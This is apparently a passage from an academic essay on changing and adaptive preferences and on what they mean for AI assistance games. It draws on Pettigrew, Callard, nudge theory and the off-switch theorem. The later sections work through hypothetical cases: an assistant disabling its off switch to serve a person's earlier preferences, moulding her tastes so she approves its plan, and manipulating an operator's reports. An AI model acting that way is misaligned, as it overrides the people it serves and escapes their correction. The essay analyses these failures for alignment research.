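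### Present, later and actual preferences

The simplest answer is to decide by present preferences. In standard decision theory, as Villiger describes it, people choose by their current preferences alone, so a later change in them poses no special problem. On this view, the young Russian signs the document and Dana stays childless.

Pettigrew tests this answer on Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. Buying it seems foolish, even though it suits his present tastes. A defender of present preferences can reply that Erik also wants his older self to enjoy life, which counts against the trip. But this reply works only if Erik happens to care about his older self. If he didn't, deciding by his present preferences would give the ninety-year-old no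 protection.

If we judge by later preferences instead, Dana should have the child, because as a mother she would be glad she did. Elizabeth Harman has shown that this reasoning can go badly wrong, and Pettigrew adapts one of her examples. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty, but the virus will be gone in three months. Waiting would produce a different child, so if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and be glad she did not wait, but that future gladness is a terrible reason to conceive now.

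A person may also come to regret whichever option she chooses. Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would consider the book a failure and wish she had never started. If she does not write it, her standards will stay the same and she will regret the missed chance. An assistant that judged each choice by the preferences she would have after making it would have to advise her against both.

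Pettigrew thinks that both cases involve the wrong comparison. "I'll be glad I did it" compares two lives from the standpoint of one later self, whereas the comparison that matters is between each life as the person living it would value it. He illustrates this with two pills that change a diner's tastes. Pill A makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream slightly more. Pill B makes him hate both, but hate chocolate slightly less. The first menu offers pill A followed by sorbet, and the second offers pill B followed by chocolate. In invented numbers:

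| Menu | Value he puts on sorbet | Value he puts on chocolate | What he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A, then sorbet | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Pill B, then chocolate | −9 | −8 | −8 |

The first menu is clearly the better dinner, even though it would leave him wishing for the other dessert and the second would leave him glad of the one he had.

The example suggests that only the preferences a person actually has should count. The philosopher R. A. Briggs holds a view of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs gives a person's actual preferences priority over those she would have had in other circumstances, but does not put her present preferences above her future ones. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* makes a related argument about a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden. How good the fiddler's life would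 be for him depends on how he would feel about it while leading it, not on how he would have felt about it if he had never led it.

This deals well with the pills, but Dana's choice will determine which later preferences become actual. An assistant that counted only those later preferences could do well by steering her into whichever life would make her easiest to please. Counting her present preferences too would limit this, since they are also actual, but the assistant would then need a way to combine the two.

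### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew compares the problem to a group decision. A person consists of many selves, one for each time in her life, and the self who is choosing acts on behalf of them all. For each option, we take the life it leads to and ask how highly each self in that life values it. We then compute a weighted average,

U(option) = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where the weights α are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. He defends averaging with a geometrical argument. If we treat each self's utilities as a point in space, then for any compromise that is not a weighted average of those points, some other compromise lies closer to every one of them.

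His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She currently values independence enough to find police work frustrating. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and she knows that as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. Leaving out her past selves, the numbers are:

| Option | Value to Aneri now | Value to Aneri later, in that job |
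|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 |

If Aneri's present self has weight *w*, police work is worth 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 − 7*w*. Conservation is worth 5 whatever the weights. The two are equal when *w* is 5/7, or about 0.71. She should join the police if *w* is 0.6, which makes police work worth 5.8, but not if *w* is 0.8, which makes it worth 4.4. Aneri and her assistant could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what she should do, if they gave her present self different weights.

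Pettigrew shows that giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves can have ugly results, even though it might seem the fairest choice. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign for modest reforms or learn to approve of things as they are. Her past, present and future selves would each value the reformed society at 6. Her past and present selves value the unreformed society at 2, but if she adapts, her future self will value it at 18. The averages are then 6 for campaigning and about 7.3 for adapting, so equal weights would require her to learn to like the oppression even though she could have reduced it.

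He responds that a person may give less weight to selves whose values are far from her present ones, and none to selves whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may also have reason to give a self more weight, for example if a past self made sacrifices that benefit her now. In his example, Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that in retirement he would rather leave the money to his children. The retired Fernando's values are distant, so they get little weight, and the more strongly he objects, the less weight they get. This works only if the weight falls fast enough as the distance grows. If it halves each time the distance doubles, the influence of an extreme later self levels off, but if it falls more slowly, a sufficiently extreme self can still determine the choice.

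These adjustments make the results more acceptable by giving much of the authority back to the present self, whose values determine which other selves count as distant or abhorrent. But they don't resolve the case of Parfit's Russian, because the young socialist and the later conservative will each give the other little weight. If his wife used the weights he held at the time, she would uphold the document one year and revoke it another. Pettigrew accepts that shifting weights can lead a person to reverse her decisions, and that someone could exploit this by making her a series of offers, each attractive when it comes, that leave her worse off than refusing them all. He denies that this makes her irrational. He may be right, but an assistant that serves her for decades still needs a way to choose which year's weights to use.

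### Finding a common scale

Aneri's table assumes that the later officer's 10 and the present Aneri's 5 are on the same scale. But as with Ines and her drinks, the numbers that represent each self's preferences have an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero. Suppose the officer would value police work at 10 and conservation work at 1. Halving both numbers, to 5 and 0.5, leaves her preferences unchanged. With equal weights, however, police work's score falls from 6.5 to 4, below conservation's 5. Police work now loses whenever the present self's weight, *w*, is above zero, because 3*w* + 5(1 − *w*) is then below 5.

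Changing the zero can also change the ranking. If we subtract 6 from the officer's numbers, police work has the value 4 for her and again loses. In a group with fixed members, subtracting 6 from one member's score for every option would lower all the options by the same amount and keep their order. But Aneri the police officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so the subtraction lowers only that option. A comparison between possible selves therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit.

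One proposal is to give each self's worst outcome the value 0 and its best the value 1. Pettigrew objects that someone could then raise the value of his lemon ice cream just by imagining a more horrible torture, because the new worst outcome would move everything else up the scale.

Another is to look for something the two selves value equally. But utilities attach to whole outcomes, which include Aneri's job. Even if joining the police has not changed how much she likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream, eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer is worth more to her than it was, because being a police officer is worth more to her. Only the gap between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same, which gives the two selves' utility scales a common unit but not a common zero.

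Pettigrew's own proposal, which he calls matching intervals, compares a change in how much a person values one outcome with a gap between two outcomes as she used to value them. Two such comparisons are enough. Suppose the officer looks back and judges that police work has risen in her estimation by as much as she used to prefer it to unemployment. She also judges that conservation work has fallen by as much as she used to prefer running her own nature reserve to it. If the earlier Aneri valued unemployment at −4 and the reserve at 9, we can calculate:

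- police work rose by 3 − (−4) = 7, from 3 to 10;
- conservation work fell by 9 − 5 = 4, from 5 to 1.

These two values determine the rest of the officer's scale. Suppose that, measured separately, she gives police work 100, conservation work 0 and teaching 50. To convert her numbers to the earlier scale, we multiply by 0.09 and add 1, so teaching is worth 5.5.

An advantage of the method is that nobody has to state how intense a desire is in absolute terms, but the officer must remember accurately how strongly she once felt, even though her values have since changed. Aneri also has to choose before she becomes the person who could look back. Her assistant could put the questions to serving officers who once resembled her, but their memories may be no more accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, L. A. Paul doubts, in a 2022 review of Pettigrew's book, that people can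 make such comparisons meaningfully. Research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests that these comparisons are difficult.

### Strangers and aspirants

Paul's other objection is that Pettigrew treats a future self as a third party, like another member of a committee. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew says that he should regard himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. Dana's choice is hard because *she* will be the mother, even though she can't yet see things as that mother would. A formula that gives some weight to the mother's values doesn't resolve this difficulty.

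Pettigrew can reply that people already talk about their future selves this way, for example when they call it selfish to save nothing for old age. His weights can also reflect how closely connected two selves are. But a large weight measures how much Dana cares about the mother, and she could care just as much about a sister. If the mother were a stranger, it would be unclear why her happiness should give Dana a *self-interested* reason to have a child. Paul's objection shows that the calculation leaves out part of what Dana is trying to decide. The calculation can still be useful to an assistant, which may have to compare the interests of earlier and later selves whether or not they are strangers to each other.

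In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard treats the later self as someone the present self is working to become, guided by values she only partly grasps. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur does not yet know what there is to appreciate in wine. She can still act on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons directed at a good of which she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp". Callard thinks many people become parents in this way. The decision to try for a child often comes in the middle of a long process of thinking and learning about having one, though it can look like a sudden leap.

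An assistant that infers preferences from choices can misinterpret aspiration. Suppose Ines starts learning about wine, and over ten evenings she picks lemonade seven times and wine three times. If her robot assumes, as before, that she picks the drink she prefers nine times in ten, it will put the odds that she prefers lemonade at 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. It will treat the three glasses of wine as mistakes and may stop buying wine. It would be right that she currently enjoys lemonade more, but it would miss that she is drinking wine to learn to appreciate it.

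To help her, the robot would need evidence of which way she is trying to change. She finishes a glass she doesn't much like, goes to tastings, asks a knowledgeable friend what she is missing and is dissatisfied with her own reactions. The most useful bottle might then be one slightly beyond her present taste, rather than the one she would enjoy most tonight or the one an expert would choose. But she might behave much the same way if she only wanted to impress her colleagues. The robot could check what she drinks alone or whether she keeps learning once they are impressed. It should also be prepared for her to give up, since she could learn more about wine and decide it isn't worth the trouble.

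The robot also cannot simply predict the taste Ines will end up with and choose bottles to suit it. She does not have that taste yet, and part of the value of aspiring is that she forms it through her own efforts. If several tastes could result, the robot's choice of bottles might determine which one she acquires.

Callard's account fits some cases of change much better than others. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, and who expects spending time with his friend Gail to change him in that way. Giang has a higher-order preference for the change, so an assistant that suggested dinner with Gail would be helping him towards something he already seeks. Parfit's Russian foresees becoming a conservative and dreads it, so he is not aspiring to the change. Aneri is in between, because she neither wants to become more conformist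 nor greatly fears it, and Callard's account gives her little guidance.

### When a third party brings about the change

Changes in preference are a more delicate matter when someone else's help produces them than when a person chooses for herself. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied this kind of help in their work on nudges. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others, such as by listing healthy dishes first on a menu. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". On the usual reading, this means the judgement they would make after the nudge, with full information and no errors of reasoning.

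According to Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), this test works when people have clear preferences beforehand and the nudge helps them act on them. It can also work when people struggle with self-control. But it gives no single answer when people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or when the nudge itself creates the preference by which they later judge it. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a passage in which Sunstein admits that the designer of such a nudge can't claim merely to be serving preferences that people already had.

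Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, discuss transformative choices, where people may be happy whichever way they go. Suppose one assistant would encourage Dana to have a child and another would encourage her to stay childless. Ten years after following either one's advice, she might sincerely say it had helped, so her approval would not show which advice was better. Paul and Sunstein suggest that directly assessing how well people's lives go might settle the question, despite serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different lives.

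Requiring the person's approval before the nudge as well as after it would forbid the first assistant from steering Dana, who now wants to stay childless, but it can still permit a nudge that leaves someone worse off. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes such a case, the Unhappy Parent. He values a childless life at 120 and life as a parent at 128. If he adopts a child, he will come to value his life as a parent at only 12, and a childless life at 8. He favours adopting both before and after he does it, but he would do better to stay childless with a slight regret, because adopting would leave him with a life he values very little.

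Pettigrew therefore applies the test to the weighted average of the person's utilities twice, from her standpoint before the nudge and after it. The table shows the calculation before the nudge, with a weight of 3/4 for the present self and 1/4 for the future one. In the case he calls the Happy Parent, a man at first prefers to remain childless but would come to love being a parent.

| Case | Parenthood, valued before | Parenthood, valued after | Weighted value of parenthood | Value of staying childless |
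|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

The revised test rules out nudging the Unhappy Parent. But with these numbers it permits the government to nudge the Happy Parent into adopting, although Pettigrew introduced that case as one where a nudge seemed plainly wrong. The test would rule out this nudge only if the man gave his present self more than about 97 per cent of the weight. The result also depends heavily on the common scale. If the future parent's 128 were 20 instead, the weighted value of parenthood would be 11, and the test would rule out the nudge.

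Anyone applying the test needs to know the weights. Pettigrew suggests looking at what the person says about her future selves, at her past choices, and at what other people say and choose. Someone who says she doesn't recognise herself in the parent she would become probably gives that parent little weight. But often a person has never settled on any weights, so there are none to discover. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when a person's other reasons leave a choice open, she can settle it by committing herself, and that the commitment helps make her who she is. If Chang is right, an assistant that filled in the missing weights would be doing something Dana should do for herself.

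Pettigrew allows nudges where there is strong evidence of how the person would set her weights if she considered the question. If nothing determines how she would set them, he thinks the nudge is wrong because it lets a government, or any other actor with great power over people's lives, shape what they want. His objection is not that it violates her autonomy, since she may sincerely endorse her new aims when she reflects on them. An assistant that advises millions of people on their careers and families could have that much power over people's lives, even if each piece of advice were gentle and everyone were grateful for it afterwards.

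### Good for the later self, bad beforehand

The later self's gratitude may even be justified. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad from another. A transformative experience may lead someone to adapt so thoroughly that what she wants is now better for her than the alternatives. Her earlier self might still have been better off with a different transformative experience that did not lead her to adapt. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

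Suppose Nadia, at eighteen, can either go to university or marry into a family that will expect her to stay at home. She marries, and over ten years she adjusts without noticing, until she cares most about running the household. At twenty-eight, her life at home is worth 7 to her, and leaving it to take a degree would be worth only 3. If she had gone to university at eighteen, her life would now be worth 9 to her. The 7 and the 3 both reflect the preferences of the Nadia who married, but the 9 reflects those of the Nadia who would have gone to university. If the numbers measure how far each Nadia gets what she wants, comparing 9 with 7 requires a common scale for the two, which is very hard to find.

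If the numbers are right, an assistant that meets Nadia at eighteen has good reason to help her get to university. If it first meets her at twenty-eight, it may serve her best by helping with the life she has, but her contentment with that life is not evidence that marrying was the better choice.

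## Where the proofs about assistance games need a fixed utility function

Anyone who wants to help Nadia has to decide whether to count her preferences at eighteen or at twenty-eight. That decision doesn't arise in the best-known theorems about assistance games, because they assume a person has only one utility function. Russell cites two such theorems in *If We Succeed*. The first is that, under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to the human. The second is that a robot uncertain about the human's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let her switch it off. Russell presents both as progress on a problem Alan Turing raised in 1951, when he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

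### Non-negative value

Russell credits the result about value to the paper in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game. The paper's main text does not state the result as a separate theorem, but a short argument shows why it holds. If the robot can always do nothing, then one possible pair of strategies is for the human to act as she would alone while the robot stays idle. The best pair must do at least as well, so on average the human is no worse off with the robot than without it.

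That average is over the robot's prior, so individuals can still lose. For example, suppose a robot must either serve a guest coffee without asking or serve nothing. Nine guests in ten value the coffee at 1, and the tenth values it at −2 because it makes them ill. Serving everyone yields an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 per guest, although one in ten would have been better off without the robot.

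Russell's conditions concern the "support and bias" of the prior. Bias matters because the robot may have the proportions wrong. If coffee makes half of the guests ill, serving it yields 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 per guest. Support matters because the robot cannot learn what its prior rules out. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a related failure in a robot that takes orders. If its model of a person's preferences leaves out something she cares about, it may keep choosing badly at least some of the time, forever.

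The prior in the basic game rules out changes of preference, so the robot could not recognise Ines's switch from coffee to tea. When preferences do change, a robot that has learned about them can do worse than one that has learned nothing. In one version of the paperclip and staple example, the human acts first and the robot then works alone, without further evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot should work as if θ, the value of a paperclip, were equal to its average under the robot's updated beliefs. If the human makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 1/3, takes the average of 1/6 and makes 90 staples. These are worth 72 if θ is still 0.2 when the robot starts work, but only 18 if her preferences have moved to θ = 0.8 by then. A robot that had learned nothing would have made 50 of each, worth 50 in total whatever θ is.

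If the robot causes the change in preferences, even the meaning of "non-negative value" becomes unclear. Suppose a woman's life without the robot would be worth 5 to her. With the robot, her preferences would change, and she would lead a life worth 8 by her new preferences but only 2 by her old ones. By her old preferences, the robot would make her worse off by 3. If we value each life by the preferences she would have while living it, and the two scales are comparable, the robot would make her better off by 3. The argument for non-negative value compares both lives using one θ, so we cannot use it to decide which figure is the robot's value.

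### Why an uncertain machine accepts an off switch

A machine with a goal usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In their game, the robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

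- carry out the plan at once, bypassing her, which is worth U;
- announce the plan and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational human lets the plan go ahead if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, or max(U, 0) for short. For every possible value of U, this is at least as much as U, which the robot would get by acting at once, and at least as much as 0, which it would get by switching itself off. The same must hold for the averages:

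E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value according to the robot's beliefs. The robot can never do better than to wait.

For example, let the plan be worth 30 with probability 0.6 and −40 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 18 − 16 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because the human stops the plan whenever it would be bad for her. The robot gains 16 by leaving the decision to her. It always gains something if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. If it is certain of U, it gains nothing by consulting a rational human, and it loses by consulting one who might make a mistake.

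Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who uses it well. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. If it were uncertain about U but could learn nothing more, it would go ahead with the plan, just as if the plan were certain to be worth 2.

The result also depends on how the human chooses. If she were replaced by lightning that strikes at random and misses the robot with probability p, waiting would be worth p × 2, which is never more than the 2 from acting at once. The robot gains by waiting for a person only because her decision depends on what the plan is worth.

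### One utility in two roles

The proof uses U for two purposes. We can write the value of waiting for a rational human as

E[U × 1(U ≥ 0)],

where 1(U ≥ 0) equals 1 if U is at least 0 and equals 0 otherwise. The U inside the brackets guides her decision, while the U in front scores the result. They are the same number because the human in the game evaluates the plan only once.

If her preferences can change, we need two numbers. Let U₀ be her earlier evaluation of the plan and U₁ her evaluation when she decides whether to stop it. Scored by the earlier evaluation, waiting is worth

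E[U₀ × 1(U₁ ≥ 0)],

which is the expectation of U₀ over the cases where she will let the plan go ahead. Nothing prevents this from being negative.

Suppose Ines plays in an amateur orchestra, and her household robot has a plan to give up her place and free her Thursday evenings. In January she values the plan at −40. During the spring she misses rehearsals and gets used to watching television, and by June she values it at +30. Switching the robot off would keep her place, which she values at 0 on both dates. In June the robot announces the plan and waits, and Ines lets it go ahead. By her January evaluation, waiting was worth −40 and the robot switching itself off would have been worth 0, so the inequality fails.

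A machine that serves U₀ therefore stops deferring to Ines once she has changed. In this case it only abandons a plan that she would now welcome, but the same reasoning is much more worrying with the signs reversed. Suppose the plan is to renew her place for another year, which she values at +40 in January and −30 in June. If the robot waits, she stops it, and the result is worth 0. If it disables the switch and renews her place anyway, the result is worth 40 by her January evaluation, so a machine that serves U₀ would override what she wants in June.

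This constructed example, in which the robot knows both evaluations exactly, proves that the inequality can fail but not that it often would. The expected loss from a change of preferences is the size of U₀ averaged over all cases, counting it as 0 wherever U₀ and U₁ have the same sign. If Ines had valued a plan at 30 in January and only 5 in June, she would still have let it go ahead, so the change would have caused no loss.

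Deference can also survive some changes of sign. Take the earlier plan, worth 30 with probability 0.6 and −40 with probability 0.4, and let x be the probability that her evaluation has changed sign by the time she decides. Scored by U₀, waiting is worth

18(1 − x) − 16x = 18 − 34x,

and acting at once is still worth 2. Waiting is better as long as x is below 16/34, or about 47 per cent. At 50 per cent her decision says no more about her earlier evaluation than a coin toss would, and waiting is worth 1, just as it is with lightning that misses half the time. A robot that serves her earlier preferences can therefore have good reason to consult her even when it thinks she may have changed, though the theorem no longer guarantees it.

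### A change of mind is not a mistake

A defender of the theorem might treat Ines's decision in June as an error, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do allow for people who choose badly. In their model of a noisily rational human, she lets a plan go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. She errs mostly when little is at stake. If β is 10, she lets through a plan worth −40 less than 2 per cent of the time. Ines lets one through because she has come to like it, and would do so every time.

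For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(U) measures how quickly her willingness to let a plan go ahead rises with its value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains most from waiting when it is very uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to U. If her willingness falls on average as plans get better for her, the average of π′ is negative and the robot should never wait.

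A person whose preferences have reversed would appear this way to a machine that still measures value by U₀. The machine would treat her like the toddler in an example from *The Off-Switch Game*, whom a self-driving car is taking to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch, because her pressing it would be poor evidence that anything was wrong. The paper also warns that a robot with another source of information about U might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A long record of what Ines wanted in January could be such a source.

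Better models of error do not solve this problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) replaces the normal distribution and the noise model with arbitrary beliefs and patterns of irrationality, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. But if Ines has changed her mind, her decision may not be irrational. A machine can classify it as a mistake only by assuming that U₀ is still the correct standard.

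### Serving the later evaluation

If the machine serves U₁ instead, U₁ is again used both to make the decision and to score the result. Waiting is worth E[max(U₁, 0)], and the original proof applies as long as the machine cannot affect U₁. Without this independence assumption, the machine could gain by changing her.

In January, Ines's robot can foresee two outcomes. If she keeps her present preferences, she will reject the plan in June, which has a value of 0. If she spends the spring watching television, she will accept the plan, which has a value of +30 as she will evaluate it then. The robot therefore gains by finding her a new series every Thursday, as long as the loss from doing so is less than 30 on the same scale. It never touches the off switch, and in June it really does wait for her decision. Carroll and colleagues find similar incentives in a more general model of changing rewards.

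A machine can therefore mould preferences in the way Russell fears without resisting control. In June, the switch protects Ines from plans she dislikes at that point, but not from influence that has already made her like the plan. She could still have used the switch in the spring if she had noticed what the robot was doing and objected.

Influence can do harm even if the underlying preference stays fixed. *Human Control* (2023) describes an operator who prefers one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each equally likely to be the one she prefers. The machine may manipulate her before she reports her preference. In one version of the case, manipulation makes her report the next number up, with 0 following 2. In the other, her reports stay accurate whatever the machine does. If the machine solves an assistance game and assigns a higher probability to the distorting version, its best policy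 is to manipulate her and then subtract one from her answer to correct for the distortion. If her reports are in fact accurate, this policy picks the wrong option every time.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when preferences respond to earlier play, no learning algorithm can guarantee a score close to that of the best fixed strategies in hindsight. In their simplest example, there are three possible preferences, but the human can send only two signals. The assistant scores 1 in each round if it matches her preference and 0 if it does not. For any sequence of preferences, some pair of fixed strategies would have matched at least two-thirds of them, by using the two signals for the two most common preferences and giving up on the rarest. Suppose an adversary chooses each new preference after seeing the history of play. Because the human and the assistant choose their strategies independently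 given that history, there is always some preference they will match with a probability of at most one half, and the adversary picks it. The pair therefore falls short of the best fixed strategies by at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a point per round on average, or at least 100 points over 600 rounds.

When the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance, their algorithms do much better. In the long run they achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed strategies would have achieved, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Independence therefore makes a provable difference even when preferences are not stable.

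The adversary is a worst case, since people do not change their preferences to defeat their assistants. The model also scores each round by the human's preference in that round, so it leaves out Ines's objection in January to what she will approve of in June.

### What silence can hide

The proofs about deference assume that the robot has the right beliefs about how people behave. Adaptive preferences can bias those beliefs, because someone who has learned that she cannot have something may stop asking for it.

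Consider a care home whose assistant plans activities for 1,000 residents. Half of them want to go to evening concerts and half do not. The home stops all evening trips. Of the 500 who wanted concerts, 400 stop asking and 100 keep asking, while the 500 who never wanted them never ask. There are now 900 silent residents, and the probability that one of them originally wanted concerts is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.9,

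or about 44 per cent.

Suppose the assistant assumes that only 5 per cent of people who want something fall silent about it. It calculates the probability that a silent resident wants concerts as 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.5), or about 5 per cent, and concludes that almost none of the silent residents ever cared for them. If a concert is worth 10 to a resident who wants one and each place costs 1, the correct probability gives each place an expected value of 4.4, which justifies offering places to all the silent residents. The assistant estimates the value at about 0.5, so it leaves the trips cancelled.

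More observation can make the error worse. If the assistant treats a second week of silence as independent evidence, its estimate falls to about 0.25 per cent. The correct figure is still 44 per cent, because the same people who gave up in the first week are silent in the second.

These numbers are as artificial as those for Ines's orchestra, and real rates of silence would be hard to measure. The example also leaves open what the 400 residents want now. They may be resigned, in Breakey's sense, and still long for the concerts. In that case one utility function describes them throughout, and the assistant only needs a better model of how people behave when they lose options. It could get one by restoring the trips in part of the home and seeing who goes. But if the residents have stopped wanting concerts, the assistant is roughly right about their present preferences and wrong about their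 past ones. Even if it knew that the correct figure is 44 per cent, it would not know whether to serve their present preferences or their past ones.

A wrong model of behaviour can also prevent people from correcting a machine even when their goal never changes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape the person wants, the next block has to go at the side. For the other shape, it could go either at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if she were building alone. When she puts a block at the side, it calculates that someone building her shape was certain to do this and someone building the other had an even chance of doing it, so the odds in favour of her shape only double. If the robot initially gave her shape a probability of 0.3, it now gives it 0.6/1.3,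 or about 0.46, and finishes the wrong shape. She cannot prevent this by putting the block on top, because that would have ruled out her shape altogether.

The solution in this case is a robot that assumes people choose their actions partly to inform it. It infers that a person who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top, so it identifies the right goal after one move. The proof covers a class of games in which one move can reveal what the person wants. Such a robot would not help the silent residents, who are not trying to tell anyone anything.

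### What assistance games assumed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made assistance games much larger and more realistic, but it mostly keeps the human's goal fixed. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in an environment based on Minecraft. The environment had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. At the start of each episode, the program picks a target house and hides it from the assistant. When the researchers recorded people building, they showed them the target as a transparent blueprint over the game.

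With the assistant's help, a simulated person needed 179 building actions instead of 245, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for an actual expert. It also learned from corrections: when a participant removed one misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones. But the reward for each step was the reduction in the number of changes still needed to match the blueprint, so if a participant had come to prefer a different roof, success would still have been measured against the original blueprint.

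Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, and another language model would judge at the end of a conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. This should encourage the assistant to ask questions and discourage it from deceiving the user. But suppose someone asks for help with a letter of resignation and decides, while discussing it, to stay in the job. The conversation would fail under the original description. A designer could write tasks that allow for such changes of mind, but would then have to say which changes count as success.

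Two 2025 papers, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, relax other assumptions by allowing for people who reason imperfectly or who cannot rank every pair of options. In the second, the human has a hidden type, which covers her tastes and how rational she is, and her message to the robot is evidence about that type. Of the two 2026 papers described above, only the one by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues lets the person's preferences vary, while *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives her one goal for the whole game.

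### The scope of the guarantees

None of this refutes the theorems, but a person with two evaluations of the same plan does not satisfy the premises of the off-switch game. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the off-switch theorem as a reason to trust a machine that will live with someone for ten years and help decide what she sees, whom she meets and how she spends her evenings.

For many tasks, the premises are close enough to true. A person's goal rarely changes while she builds a house in a game or has a robot carry boxes upstairs. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for thirty years has a settled taste, and a robot that makes the coffee can do little to change it. Even over longer periods, preferences may change without reversing the decisions that matter, and in that case deferring to the person has no downside.

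Transformative choices cause trouble for a different reason. The human in the off-switch game knows U, but Dana does not know what being a parent would be worth to her. Suppose she knows no more about the value of a plan than her assistant does, and both think it is worth 30 with probability 0.6 and −40 with probability 0.4. She will let the plan go ahead because its average value, 2, is positive. Waiting for her decision is then worth 2, the same as acting at once. Her decision gives the assistant no information, so its uncertainty is no longer a reason to consult her. There may be excellent reasons to let Dana decide for herself whether to have a child, but they do not follow from the theorem.

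Jayamma had accepted her low wages before any assistant could have met her, and she may satisfy every premise. If her preferences are now stable, and an assistant neither alters nor misreads them, both theorems apply to her. The assistant will have non-negative expected value by her own utility function, and it will let her switch it off if it proposes to help her demand equal pay.

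## Whether a larger fixed utility function can absorb the change

Jayamma may satisfy the premises of the theorems because her preferences are settled. A defender of fixed-utility assistance can argue that Ines, Dana and Parfit's Russian do too, and that the examples so far described their utility functions too narrowly. Ines's love of coffee or of her orchestra would then depend on something deeper that stays the same, and a designer could still apply the theorems by letting θ stand for it.

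### Constant tastes and growing skill

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone. On their account, people ultimately want things such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music, which they produce by combining what they buy with their own time and skill.

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall attributed this to a change in the man. Stigler and Becker reply that the listener has built up "consumption capital". Practice lets him get the same appreciation in less time, so he consumes more of it, though he values it just as he always did.

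A small model shows how this works. Suppose Clara starts listening to string quartets. Let *c* be the hours a week she listens in a given year and *S* her stock of listening skill. Half of the stock fades each year, and listening adds to it:

next year's *S* = 0.5*S* + *c*.

The year's listening, compared with the best other use of her time, is worth

*u*(*c*, *S*) = (3 + 0.2*S*)*c* − *c*²/2.

The first term makes each hour worth more as her skill grows. The second reflects the increasing value of what she gives up as she listens more. If Clara considers only the current year, she stops at *c* = 3 + 0.2*S*, where listening a little more would add nothing.

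| Year | Skill | Hours a week | Value of the year's listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
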